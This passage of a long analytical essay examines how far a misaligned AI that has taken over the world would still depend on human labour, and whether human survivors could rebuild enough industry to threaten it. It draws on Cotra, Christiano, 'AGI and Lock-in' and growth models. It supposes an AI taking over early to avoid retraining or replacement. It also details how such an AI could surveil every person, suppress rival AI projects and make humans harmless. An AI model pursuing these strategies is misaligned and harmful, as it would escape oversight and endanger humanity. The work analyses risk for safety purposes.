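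The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks AI will take much longer to be able to do without human industry. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gave this less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He is cautious partly because sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier and still haven't. Lee expects humanoid robots to have trouble with touch, fine movement and, above all, durability. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is a poor substitute for a worker who lasts for decades. He would allow 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots.

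Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AIs on the industry's unwritten knowledge, because automating chip production is profitable, and that future AIs may be much better at learning by trial and error. An incumbent AI could also make the engineers teach it, an option neither Lee nor Cotra discusses.

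Much of their disagreement is about whether robots are limited more by their software or their bodies. Cotra suspects the software, which better AI could improve quickly. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports a result that supports her. The company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and they completed 56% of the trials. A model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed only 9%. Better training therefore made a large difference, but tasks like folding towels don't test strength or durability much, and a 44% failure rate is too high for looking after a power station.

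Few humanoids do industrial work so far. Denain and Rivière estimated in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that the world produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, with 13% going to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, in *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). DIGITIMES reported in *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) that shipments for the first three quarters passed 38,000, and that most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public venues. Owens reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026) that Elon Musk thinks Tesla could ship its humanoid to customers in 2027.

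Robot production could grow quickly from here, but Denain and Rivière assume in their forecasts that human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. An AI in control that wanted to build robots that quickly would have to keep those people at work or already have machines that could replace them.

The AI would not need everybody, however. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the labour of tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to track how that number falls. She imagines a stage at which a thousand unskilled people wearing head cameras and earpieces could do the last physical tasks under an AI's direction. Lee accepts that AI-directed labour could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thinks it would require tens of millions of people, because the last 1% of the work is spread all over the world and needs people on site, at a mine in Chile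 for example.

The number of people the AI relies on affects its vulnerability during this period more than the date it becomes fully self-sufficient. If it needed only a thousand people, it could watch them constantly and would have little to fear from a strike, but if it needed fifty million, it would have to leave whole regions with working industry, and many of the workers would know how to damage it.

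### What would close the window

Six conditions would together close it:

1. Robots can run the AI's power supply, and repair it and one another, without human labour.
2. The AI can make new chips, or has enough spares to last until it can.
3. It has tried out the whole chain, from the mines to the chip factories, and knows that it works.
4. It runs in so many places that nobody could stop it by attacking a few of them.
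5. It controls the nuclear weapons and large computing sites, and no human group is close to finishing a rival.
6. It is so far ahead that a new rival could not catch up before the AI found and stopped it.

An AI with its own power, chips and tested skills could do without human industry, but people might still be able to bomb its data centres or finish a competing system. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* describes an AI that has secretly taken over one country and is building a robot economy there. The AI would be most vulnerable to attack from other countries during construction. This might take about a year, by the article's rough guess, and the main difficulty would be building chip factories. The robot economy would then have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy and include hidden data centres that could survive retaliation. An AI that already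 ruled every country would have less to fear during construction.

The danger could also end while the AI still needed people. The same article says that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving humans, and Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could keep robust control while humans still did key physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of people who could, in principle, overthrow them together. Such rulers stay in power because their subjects find it hard to organise, and an AI that could read most messages would make organising much harder. So self-sufficiency only roughly marks the end of the danger, which could come sooner if people cannot act together, or later if they keep weapons or computers that the AI has failed to find.

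The window may also never open. In a later essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages in the automation of AI production, which covers everything from chips to power plants. At "adequacy", machines could just barely keep producing without humans, though output would fall catastrophically. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow production more than removing the humans. At "supremacy", removing the humans would increase output. An AI that killed everyone at the first stage would survive but lose nearly all its production, so it would still have good reason to keep people at work.

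Cotra expects AI research to go through these stages before production does. By the time AI reaches supremacy in production, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and she thinks taking over the world would be trivial for AI systems that wanted to. Humans would then have lost their economic hold over the AI before the takeover began. There might still be a short struggle over hidden weapons or unfinished AI projects, but survivors could not cut off the AI's supply of power or parts.

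A patient AI therefore has some reason to wait until people have automated the economy for it, but an AI that expects its developer to replace or retrain it soon might not be able to wait. The length of the window depends on when the takeover happens as well as how capable the AI is. Humans have the most leverage if the takeover happens early.

### A transition that lasts decades

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that the incumbent might not want to improve itself as fast as possible, contrary to the assumption so far. The essay is about AGIs, which it defines as AIs that can develop technology without limit and without essential human input. They would have large advantages over people, because they think faster, copy themselves and combine what many copies have learned. But the first ones might not be much more intelligent than the most intelligent humans.

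Such AIs would face the same alignment problem as their makers. A superintelligence they built without knowing how to align it might care no more about their goals than about human ones. As they became smarter and saner, they might take this danger more seriously than the AI companies do, and influential groups of them might establish a lasting pause in developing superintelligence. The essay suggests that superintelligence might then arrive decades after it first became technically possible. In the meantime, the AGIs would not have an overwhelming advantage over a humanity that had AGIs of its own, though according to the essay they would be more likely to win a conflict.

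This undermines the reply to Soares that opened this section. The commenter assumed that a superintelligence would stay ahead of humanity by building better successors, but acknowledged that it would have to make sure they shared its goals. If the incumbent is only an AGI and cannot make sure of that, it may have to stop building them. A reckless human group could then overtake it, perhaps by building a superintelligence that nobody controlled. The incumbent would therefore have more reason to suppress human AI research during its own pause.

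The pause might not happen. One reader thought it unlikely because it requires AIs to be as attached to their present values as many humans are, and expected any real AGI to press ahead. The essay allows that alignment might be easy, or that a careless company might build a superintelligence before anyone could agree on a pause. If AGIs did pause after a takeover, they would have decades to build robots, spread out their data centres and confiscate chips. They could become self-sufficient without becoming any smarter, and humanity would then lose most of its leverage.

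People whose industry had survived might still build a rival in those decades if they could hide the work. People whose industry was damaged might have time to repair some of it. Scattered survivors would probably still be farming when the pause ended.

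## The view that a growing gap makes human rebuilding irrelevant

Human engineers may still threaten an AI after it no longer needs human workers. Some people think this threat would shrink as the AI kept adding factories, computers and inventions. On this view, the survivors could eventually rebuild everything their ancestors had and still make no difference to the AI.

"Irrelevant" can mean three things here:

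1. Humans cannot win. They might do damage, but they could never remove or replace the AI.
2. Humans cannot do noticeable harm. Even their best attempt would cost the AI next to nothing.
3. Humans are not worth any precaution. The AI could ignore them completely and nothing would go wrong.

The third claim doesn't follow from the second, though it is easy to assume that it does. A burglar can't take over a large bank, and he probably can't steal much from one with a good vault, but the bank still needs the vault.

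### What a trillionth of an economy would buy

Christiano gave the boldest numbers in his reply to Soares. He estimated that the AI would use well under a trillionth of its resources and face well under a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. He thought an AI that strong would gain almost nothing by killing humans to win a conflict.

Christiano's point was mainly about motives. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than that gain. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

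Nobody could guard a planet against a rebuilt human industry for $100 a year, so Christiano must have had in mind an economy enormously larger than today's. Energy use gives a rough idea of how much larger. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and a trillionth of that is 20 watts, enough to run one human brain. The Sun puts out roughly twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so if an AI captured all of it and devoted a trillionth to security, that would be about twenty times what humanity uses now. Christiano's estimate is believable for an AI that has industrialised the solar system, but not for one that has only taken over the power stations already on Earth.

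He also doesn't say what period the one-in-a-billion chance covers. If it is a constant yearly chance, serious trouble has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening over a million years and is almost certain over five billion. If it covers the AI's whole future, the claim is much stronger. A growing capability gap would make that stronger claim more plausible, because the yearly chance should fall as the AI pulls further ahead.

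Either way, since the AI has already spent resources on precautions, the estimate supports the claims that humans cannot win and cannot do noticeable harm, but not the claim that the AI could ignore them. If anything, the AI has good reason to take the precautions because they use so few resources. Suppose they use a trillionth of the AI's resources, and that without them humans would have a one-in-a-million chance of taking everything. The expected loss they prevent would then be about a million times the resources they use. The AI would do better without the precautions only if humans, left entirely alone, had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of taking everything. Christiano doesn't argue that their chance is anywhere near that low.

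His estimate also leaves out other AIs. He thought that if humanity died after a takeover, the most likely reason would be a conflict between powerful AI systems. An AI with no competitors gains almost nothing by growing a few days faster, but in a war a few days could decide which side gets most of the resources. People who could do nothing to a lone AI might be in the way of one side in a war, or useful to the other. If many AIs are in control together, they avoid this problem only as long as they keep coordinating.

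### Making humans harmless for less than they consume

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* reaches a similar conclusion from a comparison with animals. The species that humans now drive towards extinction are often a burden to preserve, partly because preserving them means tolerating the damage they do. The essay argues that a superintelligence at technological maturity, with nearly all the technology that physics allows, would have no use for humans and so no reason to exploit them as people exploit farm animals. The essay adds that if the AI's advantage over humans was large enough to cover any danger they might pose in future, it could keep them alive and well with very few resources, since the machinery for doing so would take only a fraction of what it had set aside for them.

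For example, suppose the AI set aside a billionth of its resources for humanity, and the machinery for security and upkeep took a tenth of that, or a ten-billionth of the total. If the human population stayed the same while the AI's domain grew a thousandfold, the machinery's share would fall to a ten-trillionth. The resources needed to guard people depend mainly on how many people there are and what they can do, not on how much the AI owns.

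In the discussion below the essay, its author explains that the machinery includes whatever makes humans harmless. "Harmless" here means only that nothing humans did could cause damage, perhaps because they could not act directly on the physical world. The AI would not have to alter their minds, and they could still think about rebellion and even work on it.

People without access to the physical world could hardly rebuild an industry in it. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* describes an extreme case, in which humanity exists only as a computation run by a superintelligence. The essay argues that such people could still make their own decisions. But any chip factory they built would be simulated on the AI's own computers. They would pose no threat, because confining them to a simulation is about the most thorough precaution the AI could take.

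The argument in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* depends on the AI caring about humanity at least slightly, and its author concedes that the small amount of resources needed to spare humanity "only helps up to a point". One reader objected that leaving the Earth a sliver of sunlight might be to a superintelligence what giving away a couple of dollars is to a billionaire, and that billionaires do not give everyone a couple of dollars. The author replied that humanity as a whole is a much more noticeable cause than any one person, and guessed that the chance of extinction is about 20%.

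The reader's objection is a good reason not to rely on the AI's charity, but it doesn't apply to the AI's precautions against humans, just as a billionaire who gives nothing away still buys locks. An indifferent AI would want humans to be harmless for its own safety, and wouldn't mind whether it achieved this by guarding them or by killing them. Its goodwill therefore affects whether the survivors live much more than whether they are dangerous.

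### How a dominant AI could stay dominant

The most detailed case is in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They conclude that an institution run by AI could probably go on pursuing the same goals for millions or even trillions of years. They assume only AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, rather than superintelligence. One of their examples is an institution that the world's major powers agree to set up, but most of the argument applies equally to a misaligned AI with its own goals.

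Such an institution would begin by storing copies of itself, its goals and everything it needs for rebuilding in many places. Digital error correction would keep the copies accurate, and no local attack or accident could destroy them all. A worldwide event could, but natural ones are rare. The paper cites an estimate of about one in 10,000 per century for the risk that a natural disaster ends human civilisation or causes a collapse from which it never recovers. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are dangerous worldwide mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years and kill crops. Human survivors would need those crops, but an AI could get through this on nuclear power or stored energy, so survivors couldn't count on a natural disaster to weaken it.

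The institution would also give all its essential work to AIs that reliably share its goals. While it still depended on humans to run power stations and chip factories, they could do it serious harm by refusing to work. After the AIs took over that work, humans would have to actively harm the institution, which it could watch for.

The institution could produce loyal AIs that far outnumber humans. In principle, it could assign one to watch each person all the time, which should work at least as well as using a loyal human. The AIs would sometimes make mistakes, but a serious attempt to overthrow the institution would probably take a long series of suspicious actions, and the institution could learn from each mistake it noticed.

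*AGI and Lock-in* gives figures for estimating the cost of assigning an AI watcher to every human. In 2022, renting hardware that could do roughly as much computation as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, a watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times world output. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so after ten years the annual cost would be a little over $2 trillion at the fastest rate and more than $100 trillion at the slowest. Watching a million scattered survivors would have been affordable even in 2022, at less than a thousandth of world output. These estimates exclude the cameras and the robots that would have to intervene when a watcher saw something.

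The paper says that watching everyone would take only a small part of what the institution could produce. For people whose industry had survived, that is true only if computing becomes much cheaper or the economy much larger. The paper predicts that AI will bring about both. It also says that such close surveillance would be far more than the institution needed for stability, and that killing everyone would go even further beyond that need.

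All this assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. The argument is about how to keep that position, and has little bearing on an AI that is still fighting for it or still depends on human industry. It isn't circular, because an AI that dominates the world today might later lose that position, and the paper gives reasons to think that the AI could keep it forever.

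A second assumption is that the institution can make AIs that stay loyal. These AIs would keep learning, and their goals might shift as they did. The paper suggests several remedies, such as starting a new copy with the original goals to judge each difficult case, or having many copies vote. It judges that an institution could, more likely than not, practically eliminate any drift it wanted to. In an extreme case, the institution could halt technological progress to prevent new developments from unsettling its goals.

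An institution that did this would stop extending its lead, like the AGIs that pause their work on superintelligence. Human rebuilding would then matter more with every century, unless the institution halted the rebuilding too.

### How much it would have to control

The authors of *AGI and Lock-in* are less sure about the minimum of control that would be enough, and they call this part of their argument more speculative. They think an institution could probably manage by preventing three things:

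- the building of weapons of mass destruction
- the rise of a competing institution of similar economic or military strength
- unauthorised travel to parts of space that it did not yet govern

People who escaped could build a civilisation beyond the institution's reach and eventually threaten it. They would have nowhere to go if the institution had already claimed all the accessible resources in space.

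The list allows a great deal of rebuilding, including farms, railways, hospitals and most factories. Unlike human dictators, who have to worry about what their soldiers believe, the institution would also have little reason to censor people's ideas, since its supporters would be loyal AIs that no human could persuade.

A rival AI built by humans would be harder to deal with than the humans themselves. According to the paper, a loyal AI might not be able to supervise a more capable one, because it might not understand what the other was doing or what the consequences would be. An institution might therefore have to stay at the frontier of AI technology, possibly by banning any system better than its own. This problem shrinks as the incumbent AI's lead over the humans grows. A superintelligence thousands of years ahead of the survivors would probably understand any AI they could build, but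 an incumbent of roughly human ability might have to stop the project before anyone switched the new system on.

The paper's main uncertainty about attacks on the institution is cybersecurity. According to the paper, some hacks might cause worldwide trouble when power is highly centralised but do less damage in a more divided world. Storing copies in a thousand places protects an AI against bombs, but not necessarily against a flaw that all the copies share. Such an attack would also need much less industry than a war. The paper therefore gives good support to the claim that humans could not overthrow a dominant AI, but somewhat weaker support to the claim that they could never noticeably harm it. It does not suggest that the AI could do without precautions.

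### Harmless, or kept harmless?

The claim that an AI would need no precautions against humans appears mostly in passing, as a comparison. In one online discussion, someone argued that humans would be dangerous to a self-improving AI only very briefly, and would then be about as threatening as a caged baby sloth is to the US military. In another, a commenter argued that AIs would have almost no reason to kill people much weaker than themselves, just as Jeff Bezos has no need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his power. The second commenter had in mind AIs living alongside humans under a shared system of laws, rather than a takeover.

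However, the sloth is in a cage. A free sloth would be no danger to the military either, but people may look harmless only because something is restraining them. Without that restraint they might be dangerous, unlike sloths or the forecasters' raccoons.

Soares raises a practical version of this problem in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*. Monitoring would have to work even while clever people tried to subvert it, which is partly why he expects the AI to kill them instead.

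Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, also sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions of people and the rest are so little trouble that it lets them live. He expects that humans who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and would either defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. Given a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die, while Greenblatt estimates about half.

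This argument is mainly about the initial fight, when humans still have armies, hospitals and power grids. It applies less well to people who have lost all of these and whose descendants start to rebuild centuries later. Levin also thinks a superintelligence could become able to kill many times more people than exist. An AI that powerful would face little threat from the survivors.

Another of Levin's points is harder to answer. He observes that when current AIs defy humans, they are usually hallucinating or have slipped into a psychotic or malicious persona. A misaligned superintelligence might therefore not weigh differences as small as a trillionth. It could exterminate people who were no danger to it. It could also neglect a precaution that required almost no resources, which would make humans more dangerous than Christiano's estimate suggests.

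If the AI does act sensibly, there is a good reply to the worry that humans are harmless only because defences keep them so. Those defences need not be aimed at humans. A minimum-wage worker who attacked Bezos would run into locks, guards and police that nobody set up with that worker in mind. An AI spread over thousands of sites would likewise need defences against accidents, faulty machines and copies of itself whose goals had changed. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that any civilisation that wants to survive has to guard against weapons that could destroy the world, so this need is not special to an institution that wants to keep power. The commenter on Soares's post who proposed several AI police per human similarly said that the police would only copy defences already everywhere in the AI's society.

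The most useful comparison is between a human-built rival and a copy of the incumbent whose goals have changed. The copy would be as intelligent as the incumbent, would know its secrets and might already be running one of its factories, while the rival would start outside the incumbent's operations with a few computers. Defences that could cope with the copy should also be able to protect the incumbent's factories from the rival.

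The incumbent AI's defences might not reveal a rival AI that people had built. The incumbent could reset its own copies or inspect their thoughts, but it could not do that to an undiscovered computer in somebody's cellar. Ordinary defences would limit what the rival could do once it attacked, but they would not stop people from building it. If billions of people still had working chip factories a year after the takeover, a cautious AI would surely want to do more than rely on these defences. But a few million farmers facing an AI with industry across the solar system could probably build a power station, and perhaps even a data centre, without provoking a response.

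An AI in that position would not need to suppress human technology. Its ordinary defences would still restrict the survivors, mostly in where they could go and what they could use. For example, the defences would keep people out of a mine the AI was already working, just as they would keep out a malfunctioning robot.

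## How fast each side could build, and whether the gap keeps growing

Farmers who set out to build a data centre would need decades at least, and the AI would keep building in the meantime. How much their descendants could matter to it depends on how fast each side grows and whether the AI's growth ever stops.

Existing research covers the two sides separately. Some studies estimate how fast an automated economy could grow while humans still own it, and others estimate how long people would take to recover from a collapse with no AI hindering them. Both sets of estimates need adjusting for a world that an AI already controls.

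### Robots that build robots

"Industrial explosion" means very fast growth in physical production once robots build robots. Today, a new factory is of little use without more workers, who can't be manufactured. If machines did all the work, production could grow as fast as machines could make more machines.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages of this growth. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

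In the first stage, AI directs human workers, much as in Cotra's example of people with head cameras and earpieces, and also reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers would become about twice as productive and organisations about three times. They also guess that the number of manual workers would double as AI took over office jobs. Together, these guesses imply roughly a tenfold increase in output. One reader doubted that the number of manual workers would double, because they already far outnumber office workers worldwide.

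An incumbent AI that had killed most people would have to skip this stage. One that had left industry intact could get much of the tenfold gain before it had many robots, but only as long as a very large workforce cooperated.

In the next stage, robots replace the human workers. Factories make parts for machines, which make parts for other machines, so the whole system can reproduce itself without any single robot having to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it, the number of robots would double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

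Davidson and Hadshar rely mainly on comparing what factories produce with what factories are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Human labour adds to the real cost, but Davidson and Hadshar think that running the factories day and night would more than make up for it. AI managers might also get two to four times as much out of the same machines, which would bring the doubling time down to a year or less.

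Their other calculation is of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive as the average worker would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months, so the robot population could double in that time. But such fast growth would require building new factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive. Accounting for this lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, though cheap AI labour in design and management brings it back down to about one year.

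But in the same appendix, they conclude that the number of real robots would probably take a few years to double at first, so a doubling time of one year is near the fast end of their range.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things generally take less time to build than large ones, just as bacteria multiply faster than large animals.

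Growth would also speed up before then, because the cost of making each unit usually falls as manufacturers make more. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, the figure they give for the economy as a whole, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, the next three nine months, and so on. The total would never exceed six years, however many doublings there were, so something else has to limit growth.

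Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate that limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains that control fairly complicated behaviour. They therefore suggest that robots could eventually double in days or weeks. Even if the doubling time never fell below six weeks, the number of robots would grow a billionfold in under eight years. Companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so that growth would bring the total to about a hundred trillion. They think roughly that many could run on 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

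Readers objected to the biological limit for opposite reasons. One said that a superintelligence should be able to beat it, since evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible replicator. Another pointed out that a solar-powered factory cannot double faster than its panels can generate the energy used to make them. Someone replied that this constraint comes from present solar panels rather than physics, since duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles in days.

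### An estimate from American industry data

One weakness of Davidson and Hadshar's comparison of dollar values is that it doesn't account for what a factory makes. A million dollars' worth of toasters can't be used to build another factory. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) deals with this by tracking what each industry needs from the others. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries.

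The full method is in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. For each industry, Binder counts the materials it uses, the buildings and equipment it ties up, and how fast these wear out. He replaces workers with robots that cost $30,000 each and with computing from data centres. He then looks for the fastest rate at which every industry could grow together if the economy reinvested everything it made. In symbols, the balance is

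x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the list of each industry's output, A gives the materials used per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, B the equipment needed, and g the growth rate. Only one value of g makes this balance with every industry producing something.

After allowing for poorer ores and construction delays, Binder gets a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. If people consume part of the output, it rises to between 1.2 and 2.2 years. He assumes no new technology beyond what it takes to automate the work. The price of robots hardly affects the doubling time, because robots and chips would be a small part of what such an economy produces.

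The real economy could not grow this fast immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, then only about two more to double again. Scrapping houses and shops for their materials would save a few months at most. The model keeps consumption at or above today's level. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output does not help, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster.

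*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* argues that better use of known methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Automated factories would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They could also use older production methods, some from as early as 1947, which need more workers but less machinery. Those methods would suit a robot economy, where labour is cheap, better than a small population of human survivors, who would be short of workers.

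Binder and Forethought probably agree partly because they make similar assumptions, but some economists reach the same general conclusion. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several models and finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even without automated research.

### What might slow the AI down

Vasco Grilo introduced Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), by saying that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair because Binder calculates a maximum.

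In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and alignment problems. They think most of these are unlikely to be decisive, but they also think high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted. Human regulation would not hold back an AI already in control, but alignment problems might if it could not trust the new AIs it needed to run its factories.

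Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that in models of this kind, growth eventually slows if each additional machine adds even slightly less than the one before. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that new ideas can make up for this, but the essay expresses doubt that research will keep yielding enough to do so. It also argues that production needs buyers, since a felled tree adds nothing to the economy if nobody buys the lumber.

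The point about buyers does not apply to an AI that wants factories for its own purposes. Binder's calculation assumes no research, so the point about research does not affect it. But the calculation does assume that a second identical factory produces as much as the first, which is true only while there is enough ore, land and energy for both.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, so total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. If robots made steel a thousand times faster but a person still had to inspect every transformer, inspections would limit how fast transformers could be built. Binder answers that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people could move to that task from the others. A self-sufficient AI doesn't need humans for any task, though some of its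 tasks may well be slow.

Chip-making may be a bottleneck. A reader of Binder's series thought it could easily be the main one, because it is so complex and slow to expand. Binder was sceptical because chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he said he had not investigated this in detail.

Mines are slow to build too. One reader raised this objection to Forethought's estimate, and another answered that a three-year construction time does not mean a three-year doubling time. An economy that doubles every year could start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. It would have to commit more labour in advance, but the construction time would not force it to slow to one doubling every three years.

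Natural resources look like a more serious limit. Binder calculates that building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil. At ten times, copper ore would be so poor that extracting the metal might soon take a hundred times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron is plentiful. Without fossil fuels, Binder expects a doubling time closer to two years than one. An AI that did not care about the climate could burn coal, which would harm the survivors.

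*Toward deep automation* argues that humanoid robots are needlessly costly, clumsy and slow for manufacturing, citing a robot hand that costs €110,000. This is a good reason to distrust calculations based on the price of a humanoid, but it does not show that automated growth would be slow. Binder agrees that specialised machines would often do better and uses humanoids as a conservative case.

An AI that starts with good robots and most of the world's industry could plausibly double its output every year or two, after several slower years. One that had wrecked that industry to win would start with much lower output, and none of these models covers its first years.

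### How long people would need

Luisa Rodriguez made the most detailed estimate of human recovery in a draft she wrote between October 2019 and April 2020. She later published it with a warning that parts are probably substantially wrong. The draft covers survivors who have lost both industry and farming. Rodriguez expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it, so the main uncertainty is how long a second industrial revolution would take.

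The first took roughly 10,000 years from the beginnings of farming, and Rodriguez uses that as her best guess for a typical run of history. If Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did, the typical wait might be 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster or slower people would go the second time:

| What differs the second time | Speed of recovery compared with the first time |
|---|---|
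| Used-up resources, but leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books and old machines | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All together | about 3 to 90 times |

This gives 100 to 3,700 years in the better case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the worse one. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, an estimate she calls very speculative. Without that estimate, the second attempt could go at half to nine times the speed of the first.

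Florian Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024) reaches a figure within that range by a different method. It allows about 2,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to farming, 2,500 from early farming to a pre-industrial state, and 500 from there to modern industry, or about 5,000 years in total under favourable conditions. Herders who survived in the Sahara would already have completed the first step, leaving about 3,000 years.

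Jehn took these lengths from separate past societies, few of which had a library full of instructions. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare. Books there could last for centuries. One of her readers was much more optimistic and expected survivors of most collapses to be using technology from well into the twentieth century within ten years, because they would understand germs and basic physics and have leftover generators.

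But people can lose a skill even with examples in front of them. Rodriguez mentions that builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures and didn't recover it until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher and a small group produces few who are better. Engineers also learn much of their work by practice, which Timothy B. Lee illustrates with the example of chip factories that lose their specialists.

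Salvage would help most in the early years. Survivors could melt down scrap metal instead of smelting ore, and turn car alternators into generators, as civilians did during the Bosnian War. A single salvaged precision screw could save a lot of time, because a workshop can use it to make many more, and inventors took 200 to 300 years to perfect the first ones. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes a less hopeful view, that aqueducts are "worthless without a society around them" to maintain them.

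Fuel would be harder to find than it was in the eighteenth century. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation and supervised Rodriguez's research, told 80,000 Hours that people have used up the easily accessible oil, so a second industrial revolution would have to follow a different path. Rodriguez, though, thinks enough coal remains near the surface. In 2018, one open mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, twice what Britain produced in 1850. Charcoal could supply some of the remaining fuel.

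None of these estimates accounts for an AI already in control that wants the same resources. An AI whose economy doubled every year would want that open coal mine within a few years. It would also want the copper wire in ruined cities, which would be better ore than most of what remains in the ground. The AI might also change the climate, and Rodriguez gives extreme warming as the main reason she has become more pessimistic about recovery since she wrote the draft. Rebuilding would probably take people longer if the AI grew faster.

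### What the two rates add up to

To see how much the difference matters, suppose people need 30 years to regain the level of output the AI started with. This figure is illustrative and does not come from any study. It might suit a region that kept its engineers and machine shops, but it is far too short for herders.

| Time the AI takes to double its output | Its growth in 30 years | Years it needs to grow a thousandfold |
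|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about a billionfold | 10 |
| 2 years | about 33,000-fold | 20 |
| 5 years | 64-fold | 50 |
| 23 years (3% a year) | 2.4-fold | 234 |

If the AI doubles its output every year, it will have grown about a billionfold by the time people catch up with its starting point. It could not grow that much on Earth alone with anything like present methods. At today's efficiency, it would need a billion times humanity's energy use, which is about 100,000 times the sunlight that reaches the planet. The AI would therefore have to spread into space or get vastly more out of each unit of energy.

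Suppose instead that it stops at a thousandfold, which would take about a tenth of that sunlight at today's efficiency. People whose economy grew by 3% a year would then need about 234 more years to match it, and they would also need another tenth of the sunlight.

If people start from nothing, the AI's growth rate makes little difference to the result. Even if the AI doubled in size only every five years, it would grow about a thousandfold in 50 years, while scattered survivors would still need centuries to rebuild. The growth rate matters much more if the survivors kept their industry, because they have nothing to rebuild. An AI that doubles every year would be only four times its original size after two years, and its lead then would come mostly from what it took in the takeover.

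A fourfold lead in production might still be enough to win a war. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a state with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. They are comparing roughly similar countries, so the 30-year figure probably understates the lead of a superintelligence over people without one.

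But the 234 years depend on the human economy growing at an ordinary pace of 3% a year. If people automated their economy and doubled it every year, it would grow a thousandfold in only ten years. The AI would also have much less warning. At 3% growth, the human economy would reach an eighth of the AI's size about 70 years before it drew level, which leaves plenty of time to respond. With yearly doublings, it would reach an eighth only three years before. Human industry is therefore much more worrying to an AI that has stopped growing if the humans have advanced AI too.

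### A ceiling on technology

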